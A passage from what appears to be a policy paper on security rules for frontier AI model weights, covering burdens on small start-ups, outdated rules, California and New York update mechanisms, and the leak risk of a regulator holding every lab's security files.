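Security rules can drive small companies out of a market. Start-ups with fewer than 50 employees told researchers that the rules for defence contractors kept them from bidding, partly because they had no security staff to do the paperwork. California and New York largely avoid this problem with their revenue threshold. The mandatory option in the RAND study would protect small companies less well, since it would require yearly audits for models trained with as few as 10^23 operations. A start-up could end up paying to guard the weights of a model that is worse than ones anyone can download. Adding the EU code's exemption for such models would solve much of this problem.

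Rules also go out of date. An official review found that the government hadn't updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than ten years, and some plants considered it irrelevant. A security expert told Mitch and colleagues that companies under rigid rules may meet every requirement and assume they are safe. The usual remedy is to require a result, such as keeping foreign states from copying the weights, and let each lab choose how to achieve it. But then an inspector has to judge whether the lab's choices are good enough, and this is the same discretion that makes SOC 2 reports hard to interpret. Repeated attack tests stay relevant longer than a fixed list of requirements because the attackers can use current methods.

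California and New York update their rules differently. California's SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend new definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them. New York's regulator can add reporting requirements on its own. A New York bill introduced in May would also have the regulator set minimum standards for the frameworks (New York State Senate, 2026).

Labs should worry most about the objection that a regulator's files, like those of the proposed oversight body for auditors, would be worth stealing. Under the mandatory option, one institute would hold every leading lab's security plan, scan results and incident reports. CISA disclosed in June 2024 that intruders had got into the online system where chemical plants filed their security plans and vulnerability assessments. It found no evidence that the intruders had copied anything, but warned the plants that their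 files might have been copied.

California lets only officials with a specific need see the reports on internal use of models, and it collects summaries instead of the underlying evidence. This reduces the danger from a leak but leaves officials with little to check. Inspectors could instead read the sensitive documents at the lab and take away only their conclusions. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar approach for voluntary audits, with full reports going to regulators only in some cases. This would make it harder to compare labs, but the government could still check a lab's claims without building a central archive of every lab's weaknesses.
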